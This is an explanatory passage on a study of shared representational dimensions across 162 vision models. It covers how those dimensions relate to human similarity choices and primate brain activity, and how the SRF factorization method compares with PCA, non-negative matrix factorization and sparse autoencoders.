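VGG-16 and four other networks had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did. The study of 162 models does not show whether this holds for newer models, because its raters did not apply the same sorting to a human embedding.

A strong version of the bias, in which vision models in general organise objects mainly by colour, texture and shape, seems unlikely because the dimensions they share are mostly semantic or mixed. But the VGG-16 study counts mixed dimensions towards the bias, while this one counts them towards conceptual content, so the same dimensions could support either description. Removing a model-specific dimension reduced the fit to that model's similarity matrix as much as removing a universal one did, so the shared dimensions are only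 part of how a network organises objects.

Most of the 162 models are also not very new. They range from AlexNet (2012) to versions of CLIP trained on larger collections of web images, and don't include DINOv2 or SigLIP.

### Shared dimensions, human choices and the brain

Mahner and colleagues then split each model's dimensions at the median universality score and used each half to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The universal half predicted 42% of the choices and the model-specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The universal half was more than twice as far above chance, but both were far below the noise ceiling. Each half has only 25 dimensions, and the percentages are averages across networks, including some that never learned to recognise objects.

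Across models, universality correlated at 0.76 with accuracy on human choices and at 0.74 with how well the dimensions predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The universal half also predicted that activity better. The narrowly trained networks may contribute to these correlations, since their narrow training makes their universality low and would probably make them do poorly on human choices too.

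Training models further to match human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of nine cases. This is better evidence of a connection because it compares each model with an earlier version of itself. It does not show whether the models moved towards something all good vision systems share or only towards the human judgments they were trained on.

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner had reported a similar result in 2025. They scored the universality of hundreds of thousands of dimensions from varied networks and compared the networks with fMRI recordings of people viewing natural images. The most universal dimensions were also the most brain-like, and reducing a network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. Bonner also co-wrote the study of 162 models, so the two studies are not entirely independent, but they used different brain data.

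The later study also describes what the shared dimensions contain, and it extends the result from brain activity to people's choices. It finds that model-specific dimensions contribute just as much as shared ones to a network's own similarities. This is compatible with Chen and Bonner's reduction to fewer than ten dimensions, which concerns what is needed to match the brain rather than to describe the network.

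Mahner and colleagues suggest that models and brains converge because the same visual world shapes them. The models also share human influences, since people took the photographs, chose the categories and wrote the captions. Many of the 162 models learned from ImageNet, and the researchers acknowledge that the models were trained on tasks that people find useful. The dimensions are universal among these models, but models trained on other material might share different ones.

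### Other ways of splitting activations into parts

SRF is one of several methods that describe a network with a limited number of parts. The others discussed here start from the network's activations.

| Method | What it reproduces | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Activations | Components are uncorrelated and may have negative weights |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | Activations | All weights and patterns are non-negative |
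| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Only a few of many features are active for each input |
| SRF | Similarities | All weights are non-negative |

*Principal component analysis* finds the directions in a layer that reproduce the activations with the smallest squared error for a given number of directions. Once one subtracts each unit's mean, these directions also give the best possible fit to the activations' dot products. For dot-product similarities, the method is therefore closer to SRF than it appears in the table, and the main difference is that SRF forbids negative weights.

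The small matrix shows how much this matters. Without subtracting the means, its two components are:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lobster | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Ladybird | 0.99 | −0.14 |
| Tomato | 0.71 | −0.71 |

These columns reproduce the similarities as exactly as "animal" and "red" do. For the dog and the tomato, the first column contributes 0.5 to the similarity and the second contributes −0.5, which add up to 0. But the first column is high for everything, and the second contrasts animals with red things, so neither corresponds to a single property.

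*Non-negative matrix factorization* describes each photograph's activations as a sum of non-negative patterns across the units. It produces one table with the weight of each photograph on each pattern and another with the units that make up each pattern. SRF produces only the first table, so it can work with human judgments, which have no units.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to reproduce another network's activations through a layer of features. In its basic form, it minimises

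loss = Σ (activation − reconstructed activation)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

for each input, averaged over many inputs. The last term resembles SPoSE's sparsity penalty. There are usually many more features than units, because a network may store more properties than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. An autoencoder might have separate features for husky fur and poodle fur where SRF has one dimension for animals. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their factorization can't recover features in superposition, or features that encode a concept at several levels of abstraction.

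They chose to factorize similarities because comparing sparse autoencoders across 162 models would require aligning 162 sets of activations and matching thousands of features. Other researchers have trained a single autoencoder on multiple models, but only on a small number of them. SRF's columns all refer to the same photographs, so they can be compared directly.

This convenience limits what SRF can reveal about mechanism. Rotating all the activations in a layer and adjusting the next layer to undo the rotation would change what every unit responds to, but the distances between photographs would stay the same, and SRF would return the same dimensions. It therefore can't identify the units or directions that carry a property. Like simulated choices, it also can't show whether later layers use the property. Conversely, SRF could miss a direction that the next layer weights heavily, because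 a direction that varies little across the photographs contributes little to their distances.

Methods that reconstruct activations supply a direction for each part, which a researcher can remove to see which outputs change. Researchers need this test even for sparse autoencoders, because accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the network uses a part. An SRF dimension comes without a direction, so a researcher would first have to find one, for example by using regression to predict the dimension's weights from the activations. The regression may find a direction that predicts the weights but isn't the one the network uses. If removing that direction didn't change how the network classified animals, the researcher couldn't tell whether the network doesn't use the "animal" dimension or the regression found the wrong direction.
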